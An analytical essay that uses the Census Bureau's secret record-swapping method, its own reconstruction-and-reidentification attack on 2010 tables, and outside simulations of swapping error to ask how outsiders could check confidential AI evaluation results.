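# Secret methods and unpublished data: what Census record swapping suggests for the independent audit of confidential AI evaluation results

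## Published results that outsiders cannot recompute

The US Census Bureau counts the country's population every ten years and publishes the results as tables, some for areas as small as a city block. In 1990, 2000 and 2010, it used record swapping to protect people's privacy. Before computing its statistics, it exchanged the records of some households with those of households in other places, which made unusual families harder to identify. The Bureau kept key details of the method secret and never published matching figures from before and after the swaps. A demographer who doubted a published figure could not recompute it, because they had neither the full procedure nor the underlying records.

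Companies that develop AI models now publish figures that leave readers in much the same position. For example, a developer may announce that a new model completed some percentage of a set of hacking exercises, but withhold most of the exercises, the full record of what the model did on them, and some details of the test setup. The percentage may well be right, but outsiders have little to check it with.

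In the 2010 census, the Census Bureau swapped the data of a white husband and wife living on Liberty Island, New York, with those of an Asian household, according to *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, an introduction by the Population Reference Bureau, a research organization. Anyone who took the island's figures at face value got the couple's race wrong, and nothing in the table marked the swap. One such swap hardly affects the totals for New York State, but users could not find out how many swaps there were or where their combined effect was large enough to matter.

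### Why the census keeps its records closed

The Bureau's secrecy starts from a legal duty. Title 13 of the US Code governs the census, and its section 9, reproduced in the Census Bureau's *Title 13*, forbids officials to use the information for anything except statistics, to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or business, or to let anyone but sworn officers and employees examine the individual reports. The Bureau alters its tables to comply with the ban on identifying publications. Nobody else can compare the altered tables with the originals because of the ban on outside readers.

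An official who breaks these rules risks up to five years in prison. Section 214 sets the maximum fine at $5,000, but the Census Bureau's *Federal Law* lists it as $250,000. The difference is probably due to a general federal provision on fines, which the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) says may override the older amount.

*The 72-Year Rule*, from the Census Bureau, describes a 1978 law that lets only the person named on a census record, or that person's legal heir, see it for the first 72 years. The National Archives then releases it to the public, as it did with the 1950 records on April 1, 2022. On that schedule, the records from 1990, the first census with swapping, would open in 2062.

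One practical reason for the law is that people who fear exposure may not answer, and many missing answers make for a bad census. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), a handbook for users of the data, also names people whom exposure could harm directly, including same-sex couples, older adults and the parents of very young children. The dangers it lists include fraud, enforcement actions and physical abuse.

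Tables without names can still reveal a person's answers, as an example in the handbook shows. Bob is the only resident of his census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures, and he reported his race as "Some Other Race Alone." Alice knows his address, so she can look up the block and learn his answer. The handbook treats this as a breach of Bob's privacy because the table would have shown a zero, and Alice would have learned nothing, if he had not filled in the form. In the handbook's contrasting case, Alice knows only that Bob lives in Montana, where 89.4 percent of respondents in 2010 reported "White Alone," and guesses that he did too. That guess relies on other people's answers, and the Bureau does not try to prevent it, because a statistic that supported no such inference would be useless.

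Disclosure avoidance is any change to published statistics meant to stop readers from identifying a respondent. The Census Bureau's earlier methods limited what it published. It dropped some tables for small areas in 1930, and in 1970 it withheld whole tables that covered too few people or households. Readers could at least see that something was missing. Swapping, introduced in 1990, left the tables full but changed the data in them. The Bureau acknowledges in its handbook that keeping the technique secret helps to protect respondents but also "prevents data users from assessing the impact" on the published figures.

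For the 2020 census the Bureau replaced swapping with an algorithm called TopDown, which it published. TopDown rests on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what an agency publishes. The agency keeps within the limit by adding random noise, that is, small chance additions and subtractions. In its simplest form (TopDown uses a close relative) the definition compares two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A publishing procedure M with some randomness in it satisfies differential privacy at level ε if, for every set S of possible publications,

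Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, any table that the agency might publish is at most about 1.1 times as likely with Bob's true answer in the records as with some other answer, so Alice learns very little about Bob from it. A smaller ε means a tighter limit and more noise. The inequality holds even if Alice knows M in full, provided she does not know the random draws, which allowed the Bureau to publish the method while keeping the records closed. In the 2020 redistricting data, the first tables that TopDown protected, the Bureau kept a few figures exact, including each state's total population and the number of housing units in each block. It added noise to the population counts of every area below the state.

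The Bureau can no longer use either system for new products. In June 2026 its parent department, the Department of Commerce, issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that bars noise infusion. The order defines this as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries. Swapping exchanges records and adds no values, but the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) expressly counts it as noise infusion. The Bureau may now protect data only by publishing in less detail (coarsening) or openly withholding a figure (suppression). Statistics already published stay as they are.

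Users accepted swapping quietly, but their silence is weak evidence that its effect was small, because users who cannot measure an effect are poorly placed to complain about it. *Statistical Imaginaries, State Legitimacy* (Sarathy and boyd, 2026) compares the reception of four statistical methods at the Bureau, drawing on interviews, archives and four years of fieldwork. It finds that simple methods with little visibility rarely caused controversy when the Bureau adopted them, though controversy could follow later, while complex and highly visible methods were prone to dispute from the outset. The study covers only four cases from one agency and does not claim a general rule, but its finding fits the handbook's admission.

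### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI systems and of the organizations that operate them. The results that resemble census tables come from the narrower activity of giving a model tasks, recording what it does and scoring the record. If a developer gives its model 200 exercises in breaking into a simulated computer network and the model completes 124, the developer reports 62 percent. That number depends on the exercises, the tools and number of attempts the developer allowed, and what it counted as success.

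Developers run many such tests on their own models. Others are run by independent organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, and by government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both government bodies have tested models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues report, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The results appear mainly in system cards, where developers describe a model's behavior and risks, and in risk reports, where they make evidence-based arguments about how dangerous their models are. System cards often include outside testers' findings alongside the developer's own.

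Users, insurers, investors and governments have reasons to care whether these numbers are right, and the developer has a commercial interest in how they look. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, and rarely lets a reader tell whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. Outsiders who want to see more usually need a private contract, on terms the public seldom sees, and the developer can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the paper's proposed remedy of more auditing, and some of them know the present arrangements firsthand.

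Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. For example, a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. Whether a developer withholds something therefore matters less than which checks the withholding prevents.

### Four kinds of check

"Checking a result" can mean at least four different things, and arguments about secrecy go wrong when they run them together.

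**Recomputing a result** means applying the same procedure to the same inputs and checking whether the same number comes out. Anyone can now do this for the 1950 census by counting a town's residents in the released records and comparing the count with the total that the Bureau published at the time. Recomputation catches arithmetic errors and invented figures. It does not catch errors in the inputs, because a household that the enumerator missed in 1950 is still missing from the records.

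An outsider can also **repeat the measurement independently**, with new inputs. The UK's AI Security Institute might write its own network exercises and give them to the model that scored 62 percent on the developer's. A similar score would be good evidence that the developer's figure did not depend on its particular exercises. A very different score could mean that the developer made an error or that the institute's exercises were harder, and outsiders could not tell which without details of the original test.

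**Reviewing confidential evidence** means showing the hidden material to a few people who promise to protect it. The Census Bureau has long done this through its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a researcher needs an approved project, a background investigation, fingerprinting and sworn status, and can expect to wait 12 to 24 weeks for approval. The researcher then works with records that the public may not see and publishes conclusions. Everyone else has to trust both the researcher and the agency's choice of what to show the researcher.

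**Verifying that a stated procedure ran** means confirming that a published number came out of the process the publisher described. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for the confirmation of any specific claim. The Bureau published TopDown, but readers of the 2020 tables still have to take its word that this program, with the stated settings, produced them. For an AI test, specialized hardware could attach a digital signature to a score showing which program produced it, and an outsider could check the signature without seeing the questions. But even with proof that the Bureau had run its swapping program exactly as designed, a demographer would not have known how far the swaps had moved the figures for a given town.

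Frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, depends on "deep, secure access to non-public information." It therefore consists mostly of reviewing confidential evidence, though an auditor with that access might well recompute some scores and repeat some tests.

### From the census to AI

Outsiders could not recompute the swapped statistics because the Bureau kept its method and the original data secret. Such secrecy does not necessarily prevent other checks, and a critic could fairly say that recomputation is the least interesting of them. Scientists often put more weight on a fresh experiment than on reanalyzing the first one's data. It is therefore unclear whether similar secrecy would defeat outside checking of AI results or only rule out recomputation. If it would defeat checking, even partly, the next question is which disclosures could restore it. The candidates are publishing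 the method, admitting vetted outsiders, giving cryptographic proof that a procedure ran, and imposing a legal duty to disclose.

Using the census to answer either question is an argument by analogy. The Bureau withheld its method and its inputs, and users could not measure how swapping had changed the tables. AI developers withhold comparable things so, by this argument, readers of AI results probably face the same problem. This inference depends on how similar the two cases are, and the similarity is open to doubt on several points. Anyone with access to a model can run new tests on it, but the 2010 census cannot be repeated. The Bureau deliberately altered its figures, whereas keeping test questions private does not alter a developer's results. Federal law required the Bureau to keep census records confidential, while developers often choose what to withhold. Some of these differences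 make AI results easier to check than swapped statistics and others may make them harder, so each needs to be examined before the comparison can support a conclusion about AI.

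## How the Census Bureau swapped records and what it kept secret

In July 2021 John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, described record swapping under oath to a federal court. The Fair Lines America Foundation had sued for unpublished 2020 figures on dormitories, nursing homes and similar institutions, and Abowd was explaining why the Bureau would not release them. His statement, *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021), outlines how the Bureau swapped records in 2000 and 2010 but omits most of the settings.

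### From the original data to the tables

The Bureau started from the Census Edited File, which held a record for each person the census counted, grouped by household, after staff had corrected errors and filled gaps. It first looked for the households that a reader could most easily recognize in the tables. Most were on blocks with few residents, and their members differed from their neighbors in characteristics such as race.

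The Bureau then selected households at random, giving the recognizable ones a higher chance. Every household could be selected except those for which the Bureau had estimated all the residents' characteristics. For each selected household, the Bureau found a household with the same matching keys in a nearby area and swapped the records of everyone in the two homes. This produced a second confidential file, the Hundred-percent Detail File, which the Bureau used to compute its tables.

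The 1990 version was simpler. The Bureau swapped pairs of similar households, and in small groups of blocks it also replaced some people's answers with a statistical model's predictions.

Two invented areas show what a swap does. Area A has a white couple with a nine-year-old, a white couple without children, and an Asian couple with a two-year-old. Area B has a white couple with a twelve-year-old, a Black couple, and a Black man living alone. The Asian family stands out in area A, so the Bureau selects it. If the Bureau matches households on the number of people and the number of adults, the only possible partner in area B is the white couple with the twelve-year-old, and the two families change places in the file.

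| Count | A before | A after | B before | B after | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Adults | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| White residents | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Asian residents | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Black residents | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Children under five | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If household h leaves an area and household h′ takes its place, a count for that area changes by f(h′) − f(h), where f is the number of people a household adds to the count. The matching keys guarantee that this difference is zero for counts of residents and adults, but for any other count it can be zero only by chance. Counts for a larger area that contains both homes don't change, because one part gains what the other loses.

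### Four settings

An outsider with the original data would still have needed four settings to repeat the procedure: the swap rate, the variables that flagged a household as unusual, the matching keys, and the rule for choosing among several eligible partners.

Abowd told the court that swap rates are "some of the most tightly guarded secrets" the Bureau has. Three months earlier, in Alabama's suit over the 2020 census, he had disclosed only that the rates changed. According to the *Supplemental Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021), the Bureau adjusted its swapping methods and rates between 1990 and 2010 because publishing accurate figures for single blocks was becoming riskier. A researcher comparing a neighborhood's racial makeup in 2000 and 2010 therefore could not tell how much of an apparent change came from a different swap rate.

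| Setting | Public | Secret | Conflicting accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap rate | It changed between 1990 and 2010 | The figure for each census | None, as no figure is public |
| Flagging variables | Small blocks and residents unlike their neighbors raised a household's odds | Which characteristics counted, and by how much | None known |
| Matching keys | Household size and number of adults, for 2000 and 2010 | Whether this list is complete | Older papers add race and Hispanic origin; an appendix by Abowd adds tenure |
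| Choice of partner | Partners came from nearby areas | How near, and how the Bureau chose among several | None known |

Outsiders also could not confirm that the software followed the settings the Bureau chose. When Abowd explained to the Alabama court what a return to swapping would involve, he listed among the steps an audit to check that the programs applied the selected rules and rates correctly. Bureau staff and committees would have handled the whole process, which he expected to take 24 to 28 weeks.

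### The disputed matching keys

The Bureau's staff have published incompatible accounts of one setting, the matching keys, which are the characteristics on which two households had to agree to be swapped. Griffin and colleagues gave a long list in a 1989 paper on the plans for the 1990 census. Laura Zayatz also gave a long list in a 2002 paper, and hers included race and Hispanic origin. But Abowd swore that in 2000 and 2010 there were two keys, the number of people in the household and the number aged 18 or older, and that swapping added noise to all the other characteristics.

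Abowd's account differs slightly in an appendix to the same declaration, where he reports that swapped households also kept their occupancy status and their tenure (whether the residents own or rent). Occupancy status adds nothing, since a home with residents is always occupied, but keeping tenure would mean that each block's count of renting households was also unchanged by the swaps.

Race matters more to most users. If race had been a key in the invented example, the white family in area B would not have qualified as a partner, and the Bureau would have had to find another Asian couple with one child nearby. Area A would still have had three Asian residents after that swap. When two households must match on the race of every member, swaps cannot change any block's count by race. If they need to match only on size and number of adults, every swap between households of different races makes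 the counts by race wrong in two blocks. People who draw voting districts assemble them from blocks and rely on counts by race to comply with the Voting Rights Act, so they had good reason to ask which account was true.

The accounts may describe different censuses. We can't tell from a 1989 paper what the Bureau did in 2010. PRB's Liberty Island example also supports Abowd's account of 2010, because with race as a matching key, the Bureau could not have swapped a white couple with an Asian household. It is less clear what happened to race counts in 1990 and 2000.

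Even the Bureau's own staff had unreliable knowledge of the keys. For years they believed that an agreement with the Department of Justice legally required the Bureau to keep each block's total population exact. When Abowd looked for this agreement, he found a single letter from March 2000, which contained no such requirement. He called the belief "an erroneous oral history" and attributed it to misreading and faulty memory.

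### Why the Bureau kept the settings secret

Swapping protects people by creating doubt. A reader who finds one Asian family in the figures for a block cannot be sure that the family lives there, since its record may have been swapped in from elsewhere. Abowd told the court that methods of this kind "must be implemented in a 'black box.'" He did not explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If the Bureau announced that it had swapped one in fifty of the households that stood out on their blocks, the reader could be about 98 percent sure that the family lived there. A reader who also knew the matching keys could search neighboring blocks for households it might have been swapped with, and perhaps work out which household lived on which block.

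McKenna and Haubach (2019) write in a Bureau report, *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*, that the agency must minimize even the perception of disclosure, because that perception can also discourage people from answering. In the Bureau's research before the 2020 census, 28 percent of respondents were extremely or very concerned about the confidentiality of their answers, and another 25 percent were somewhat concerned.

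An attacker does not need to know the swap rate, which weakens this defense. The Bureau could not swap most households without ruining its statistics for small areas, so anyone who assumes that a given record is genuine will usually be right. Keeping the exact rate secret prevents the attacker from knowing precisely how likely that assumption is to be right, but it does not make the assumption less accurate.

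### The Bureau attacks its own tables

In January 2010, before the Bureau published that year's census results, the chair of its Disclosure Review Board, which approves data releases, doubted that swapping could protect future censuses. The chair pointed out that 40 percent of the blocks in North Dakota contained a single household. In 2015 the Bureau set up a team to examine its methods. Between 2016 and 2019 the team simulated an attack on the 2010 data, first rebuilding individual records from the published tables and then attaching names to them.

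The first stage can be simple enough to do by hand. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the block has one resident, who is white. A second shows that its white resident is a man between 25 and 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Anyone can combine the three tables to get the full description, which no single table contains.

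For a block with more residents, the attacker treats the tables as a set of equations. The 2010 block tables distinguish two sexes, 38 age groups, 63 combinations of races and two ethnicities (Hispanic or not), which makes 9,576 possible kinds of resident. Let x_r be the unknown number of residents of kind r. Each published figure is then a sum over the kinds that belong in its table cell:

Σ x_r (over every r in the cell) = the published count, where each x_r is a whole number and at least 0.

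Commercial software can find values that satisfy all of a block's equations at once. The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables the Bureau had published.

If several solutions fit the same tables, the attacker does not know which one is real. The team therefore computed, for each block, an upper limit on how far any two solutions could differ. In 70 percent of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the limit was zero, so only one set of records could have produced the tables, and the attacker could prove it without seeing any confidential data. On one such block in Jefferson County, Alabama, the tables determine the sex, age group, race and ethnicity of all 16 residents. Nationwide, any two solutions could differ in at most 20.1 percent of the records. More tables narrow the possibilities. With two of the 34 sets left out, the number of people on fully determined blocks fell from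 97 million to 83 million. Outsiders can check this stage because Abowd and colleagues published the programs and a sample of the results.

The attacker recovers the swapped file this way, so the protection from swapping is still in place, but it turned out to be small. In the version of the attack that Abowd described to the court, 48.3 percent of the reconstructed records agreed exactly with the swapped file on block, sex, age in years, race and ethnicity, and 46.5 percent agreed with the original data. Most of the errors in both comparisons were ages a year or two off. Allowing a one-year difference raised the figures to 73.3 and 71.0 percent.

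In the second stage, the team took names, addresses, sexes and birth dates from five commercial databases that the Bureau had acquired around 2010. It worked out which block each address was on, then searched the reconstructed records for a person of the same sex and age on that block. If it found no exact match, it accepted an age one year off. Each match gave a named person a race and an ethnicity, which the commercial files had not supplied. The team then compared the matches with the original data and counted a match as correct if the person, block, sex, race and ethnicity all agreed and the age was within a year.

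This produced 138 million matches, of which 52 million (38 percent) were correct, equal to 17 percent of the population. The team regarded this as the best case for respondents, since a real attacker might have better files. For the worst case, the team replaced the commercial data with the names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself. Correct matches rose to 179 million, or 58 percent of the population, and three in four matches were correct.

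The averages conceal a large difference between small and large blocks, which Abowd reported to the Alabama court:

| Residents on the block | People living on such blocks | Matches that were correct, commercial names | Matches that were correct, census-quality names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 8.1 million | 72% | 97% |
| 10–49 | 67.6 million | 54% | 92% |
| 50–99 | 69.1 million | 42% | 82% |
| 100–249 | 80.0 million | 35% | 72% |
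| 250–499 | 42.9 million | 29% | 65% |
| 500–999 | 27.0 million | 25% | 58% |
| 1,000 or more | 14.0 million | 21% | 53% |

The attack was most reliable on the smallest blocks, where the Bureau had concentrated its swaps. A match there was very likely to be right. But even with census-quality names, the team found only about half as many matches as there were residents on these blocks, compared with 70 percent on blocks with 10 to 49 residents. Swaps probably explain part of that gap, because a family whose record has moved elsewhere will usually match nobody at its real address.

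The attack did not use the swap rate, the flagging variables or the rule for choosing partners, so keeping them secret did nothing to prevent it. Secrecy may still have prevented a worse attack. Abowd and colleagues did not try to undo the swaps statistically, and an attacker who knew the settings would have had a better chance of doing so.

### Was the risk overstated?

The best-known critic of the attack is Steven Ruggles, a demographer whose institute, IPUMS, distributes census data to researchers. Ruggles, who was Alabama's expert in the 2021 suit, argued that the reconstruction did little better than a random number generator combined with a simple rule for assigning race and ethnicity. On a block with several hundred residents, almost any made-up combination of sex and age will match somebody, and if nearly everyone there is white, guessing "white" will usually be right. A large number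 of correct records may therefore show only that people tend to resemble their neighbors, and the handbook for the 2020 data itself states that such inferences are not privacy breaches.

He also objected that the attacker would usually be wrong. With commercial names, 62 percent of the matches were false, and someone without access to the confidential records had no obvious way to pick out the true ones.

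Abowd answered first that Ruggles had applied the wrong standard. Forty-four percent of the population has a unique combination of block, sex and age in years. The Bureau's rules for publishing individual records required any identified area to have at least 100,000 people, so they would never have allowed a file of such records to identify blocks. Because the tables could be turned back into such a file, they had broken the Bureau's own rules. His argument is correct, but it will not persuade a critic who doubts that those rules reflect any real danger.

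His second answer is stronger. Random guessing does best on crowded blocks and badly on sparse ones, while the Bureau's attack does the opposite. An attacker can also tell which matches to trust, because the Bureau published the exact population of every block in 2010. Using the commercial files available at the time, an attacker who kept only the matches on blocks with fewer than ten residents would have been right 72 percent of the time, and could have confirmed some matches by knocking on doors.

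Neither answer fully separates what the attack revealed from what a good guess would have. The 2025 paper comes closer because it focuses on people who are unique on their block and whose race and ethnicity differ from the block's most common combination, so a guess based on the neighbors is wrong for every one of them. There were 3.4 million such people on the perfectly reconstructed blocks, and Abowd and colleagues report that an attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy. For such vulnerable people more generally, accuracy ranged from 60.3 to 95.4 percent, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were.

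Ruggles's objection seriously weakens the headline figures. Many of the 52 million correct matches, and of the 179 million, must concern people whose race anyone could have guessed from the block, so the attack added little to what was known about them. The objection does not apply to the 3.4 million people who differ from their neighbors. They make up only about 1 percent of the population, but they are the people swapping was supposed to protect. The paper cites several groups of researchers, including Ruggles in a 2024 article, who still consider such attacks ineffective or no better than guessing.

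Outsiders can rerun the reconstruction, but they need the original data to count the correct matches, so critics have to take the Bureau's success rates on trust, just as users had to with its swapped tables. Abowd told the court that JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, had reviewed the work and confirmed the risk. Most of the paper's authors work or used to work for the Bureau, and Abowd was defending its choice of a replacement for swapping. He conceded that the older methods usually do not fail. The attack was a simulation, and its results include no respondent whom someone outside the Bureau actually identified.

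### Figures that looked exact

While the swapped tables were in use, most data users treated the figures as exact. Every cell held a whole number with no margin of error. Users had also asked for full tables. According to Abowd, their dissatisfaction with the gaps that suppression left was one of the two reasons the Bureau had given up suppression before 1990.

If his account of the keys is right, users of the 2000 and 2010 data could trust that swapping had not changed any block's total population or number of adults. Swapping could have changed any of the counts by race, detailed age and type of family, which appeared in the same tables and looked equally precise.

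## What outsiders could work out about swapping without the method or the data

A demographer who wants to know how far swapping moved a statistic s, such as a county's number of Asian residents, is looking for

error = s(released data) − s(original data).

To measure the error that swapping introduced into a census count, a demographer would have to compare the published count with the count from the original data, which for the 2010 census stay closed until 2082. If they had the Census Bureau's full swapping procedure, they could run it many times on made-up records to learn how large such errors tend to be. They could also take the same file from before and after swapping and try different settings until they reproduced the change. The Bureau released neither the full procedure nor such a pair of files. Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping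 on the US Decennial Census* that it did not even publish an artificial dataset with a swapped version.

Outsiders could deduce from descriptions of the procedure that swapping left some counts unchanged. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) collects the Bureau's scattered statements about the 2010 procedure. According to one of them, both households in a swap were always in the same state, so swapping could not change any state's totals. By Abowd's account of the matching keys, it also left each block's population and number of adults unchanged. Outsiders had to estimate how much swapping changed the racial makeup of a county or neighborhood.

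### Rebuilding the procedure

Ballesteros and colleagues wrote their own swapping program. They based it on Bureau publications, court documents and informal interviews with Bureau employees, and made plausible choices about details missing from these sources.

The team had a few clues about the swap rate. Bailie and colleagues use a "purported" rate of 2 to 4 percent, which they take from a 2022 article by danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy. Abowd had stated that the rates the Bureau considered for 2020 were higher than those it used in 2010, and a 2021 Bureau presentation gives examples between 5 and 50 percent. The team chose 2 percent as a reasonable low rate and 10 percent as a reasonable high one.

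The Bureau's attack on its own tables allows a rough check of that range. When the Bureau compared the reconstructed records with the original data instead of the swapped file, the share that matched exactly was just under 4 percent lower in relative terms. That fits a swap rate of a few percent better than a rate of 10 percent. The check is rough because the records that matched were not a random sample of the population.

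The team followed Abowd in using the number of people and the number of adults as the matching keys. They cite two documents by Bureau staff in support. One reports that each block's total population and adult population were the same before and after swapping in 2010. This is weak support, since a longer list of keys could also have kept those totals the same. The other, an evaluation of the 2000 census by Philip Steel and Laura Zayatz, is more useful. It found that swapping had increased the number of zeros in the tables for the unusual characteristics it targeted. A swap can reduce a block's count of Asian residents from three to zero only if the incoming household has fewer Asian members than the one that left. So if race was among the targeted characteristics, as seems likely, it was not a matching key in 2000.

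The program decides which households stand out by counting how many others on the block have the same number of adults, Hispanic members and members of each race. The fewer matches a household has, the higher its risk. The program sorts households into four tiers by risk. It always swaps those in the top tier, as the Bureau did, and swaps those in the other three with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 until it reaches the chosen rate. It swaps each selected household with one of the ten nearest households that match it on both keys and are in a different tract, a neighborhood-sized area made up of many blocks.

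The team also built a second version, which picks partners from the 100 nearest households and swaps fewer households from the second-highest tier. Most results hardly changed, but some maps of which counties gain or lose residents of a given race looked noticeably different. The demographer wanted to know the error in a particular county, and the program is a less reliable guide to that than to the typical size and direction of errors.

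Outsiders cannot fill some gaps in the public record. The Bureau said that only households whose answers were all estimated were exempt from selection. But Bailie and colleagues found another statement in which the Bureau said it did not swap in blocks where too many answers were estimates. The two statements conflict except under a strained reading. Ballesteros and colleagues add that nobody outside the Bureau knows whether it used the same algorithm in every state, or how much its staff intervened by hand.

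Finally, the team generated synthetic 2010 households for the program to swap. They used a published method that fills each block with households whose combined statistics match the Bureau's tables. They then compared the synthetic data before and after swapping in Alabama, Nevada, Texas, Vermont and Wisconsin.

### What the simulated swaps changed

In Alabama the mean absolute error, apparently the average miscount per block and racial group, was 0.22 people at the 2 percent rate and 0.63 at the 10 percent rate. Vermont had the smallest errors (0.13 and 0.35) and Nevada the largest (0.47 and 1.49). Five times as many swaps produced only about three times as much error. One likely reason is that the program starts with the most unusual households, which tend to be large. Households of one or two people make up 62 percent of all households in Alabama, but only 21 percent of those swapped at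 the lower rate and 34 percent at the higher, so the additional swaps moved fewer people each.

At the county level, large racial groups had the largest absolute errors, but small groups generally had much larger errors relative to their size, especially at the 10 percent swap rate. In rural counties, even 2 percent swapping produced relative errors for small racial groups at least as large as those the team found for TopDown.

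That comparison probably makes TopDown look worse than it was. Since nobody outside the Bureau has the original data, the team measured TopDown's errors against the published 2010 figures, which the Bureau had already swapped. The measured differences therefore include errors from both swapping and TopDown. Several earlier studies that warned about TopDown's effect on small populations had the same problem because they also used the swapped figures as their baseline.

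The team next asked whether swapping made neighborhoods look more or less racially mixed. They measured this with entropy. If p_r is the share of a tract's residents who belong to racial group r, the tract's entropy is

H = −Σ p_r log p_r.

A tract's entropy, H, is zero when all residents belong to one group and highest when all groups are the same size, so a higher value means a more mixed tract. The paper describes higher entropy as a sign of segregation, which is backwards, but its later reasoning uses the correct interpretation. Average tract entropy in Alabama was 0.598 before swapping, 0.603 after swapping at 2 percent and 0.624 at 10 percent. Average entropy also rose in the other four states.

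On balance, swapping made tracts more alike and therefore more racially mixed. This surprised the team, because the program targets households that are unusual where they live, and removing them ought to make a tract more uniform. Removing them did lower entropy, but the program also replaces each one with a household chosen without regard to race. Many targeted households are also unusual for reasons other than race. White people are 69 percent of Alabama's population but made up 39 percent of the people in targeted households at the 10 percent swap rate, often because their household was large or included people of several races.

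The added mixing affects a calculation that courts rely on in voting-rights cases. Ballots are secret, so experts use ecological regression to estimate how each racial group voted. They plot each precinct's vote for a candidate against the share of its residents who belong to the group, fit a straight line, and use the line to estimate the vote in a hypothetical precinct where everyone belongs to the group.

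In two invented precincts, a candidate has the support of 20 percent of white voters and 90 percent of Black voters. One precinct is 10 percent Black and gives the candidate 27 percent of its votes. The other is 90 percent Black and gives the candidate 83 percent. A line through these two points correctly predicts 90 percent support in an all-Black precinct and 20 percent in an all-white one. If swapping changes the published Black shares to 15 and 85 percent, the line becomes steeper, because the votes come from election returns and stay the same. It then predicts 95 percent support among Black voters and 15 percent among white voters, which makes the two groups look further apart than they are.

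Ballesteros and colleagues found an error in this direction when they applied 10 percent swapping to Alabama's 2018 election for lieutenant governor. Differential privacy had the opposite effect. Its noise scatters the published shares at random without pulling them toward the middle, which weakens their apparent connection with the vote and flattens the line. The team used a simplified version of TopDown and deliberately exaggerated the noise, so only the directions of the two errors are comparable. Giving populous precincts more weight nearly eliminated the error from differential privacy, but not the error from swapping. An analyst who assumed the old data contained TopDown's kind of noise would therefore have corrected them in the wrong direction.

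### Correcting a published figure

The same simulation offers a way to correct published figures. For any statistic s, a researcher generates synthetic data, swaps them many times, and records the change each time:

Δ = s(swapped synthetic data) − s(synthetic data).

If the program behaves like the Bureau's, the unknown error in the published figure is like one more draw from the same distribution as Δ. When the values of Δ cluster tightly around an average E[Δ], subtracting that average removes most of the error:

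s(original) ≈ s(released) − E[Δ].

When the possible errors are widely spread, the correction is of little use, because the researcher cannot tell which of them the Bureau's single run produced. The team compared pairs of runs to gauge this spread at the block level, a technique adapted from work on TopDown by Christopher Kenny and colleagues.

The spread is not the only source of doubt, and Ballesteros and colleagues advise researchers to report Δ for a range of swap rates. An invented county with a published count of 400 Asian residents shows why. A researcher runs the program 1,000 times at each of two rates and gets these results:

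| Assumed swap rate | Average Δ | Standard deviation of Δ | Corrected count | Range of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +8 | 3 | 392 | 386–398 |
| 10% | +40 | 6 | 360 | 348–372 |

If the researcher knew the swap rate, chance would leave them unsure of the count by 6 people in one case and 12 in the other. Without the rate, they can say only that the count was probably between 348 and 398. The ranges for the two cases don't overlap, and a million more runs would make each average more precise without narrowing the gap between them. The Bureau could close that gap by publishing the swap rate.

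Even the wider range depends on the rest of the program being right. If race was a matching key after all, swapping never changed the county's count, and the correct answer is 400, which lies outside both ranges.

The team writes that its results "should not be viewed as authoritative claims" about the exact effects of swapping, and that some of the effects may be artifacts of its program. The Bureau also rounded, capped or censored some entries, which the program does not imitate. Another weakness is that the team built the synthetic households to agree with published tables that the Bureau had already swapped, so the simulation shows the effect of swapping a second time.

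### Three teams, three sets of assumptions

Other researchers have approached the problem with different stand-ins for the missing data and method. Christ, Radway and Bellovin, in *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, published in 2022, simplified the procedure until they could analyze it on paper. In their model, each person's record has the same probability κ of being replaced by a record drawn at random from the whole dataset. Let α be a group's share of a small area and β its share of the whole dataset. Of the area's records, a fraction 1 − κ stay and contain the group at rate α, while a fraction κ are new and contain it at rate β. The expected share after swapping is therefore

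(1 − κ)α + κβ = α + κ(β − α).

The average error, κ(β − α), grows with the swap rate and with the difference between the area and its surroundings. In a 40 percent Asian neighborhood in a 5 percent Asian state, the Asian share falls by an average of 0.7 percentage points at a 2 percent swap rate and 3.5 points at a 10 percent rate.

Christ and colleagues present the absolute value of this quantity as the expected size of the error. This slightly understates the error from swapping, because the formula measures only the systematic part and leaves out the part due to chance. The formula gives zero for an area with the same makeup as the state, but random replacements would still push that area's count up or down in any particular run.

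The formula also gives some idea of how much it matters that Ballesteros and colleagues started from swapped data. A first round of random swapping moves the share toward β by κ(β − α), and a second round moves it by a further κ(1 − κ)(β − α). At a 10 percent rate, the second shift is a tenth smaller than the first, so a correction based on the second shift would be a little too weak. It is much less clear whether the same holds for swaps that target unusual households.

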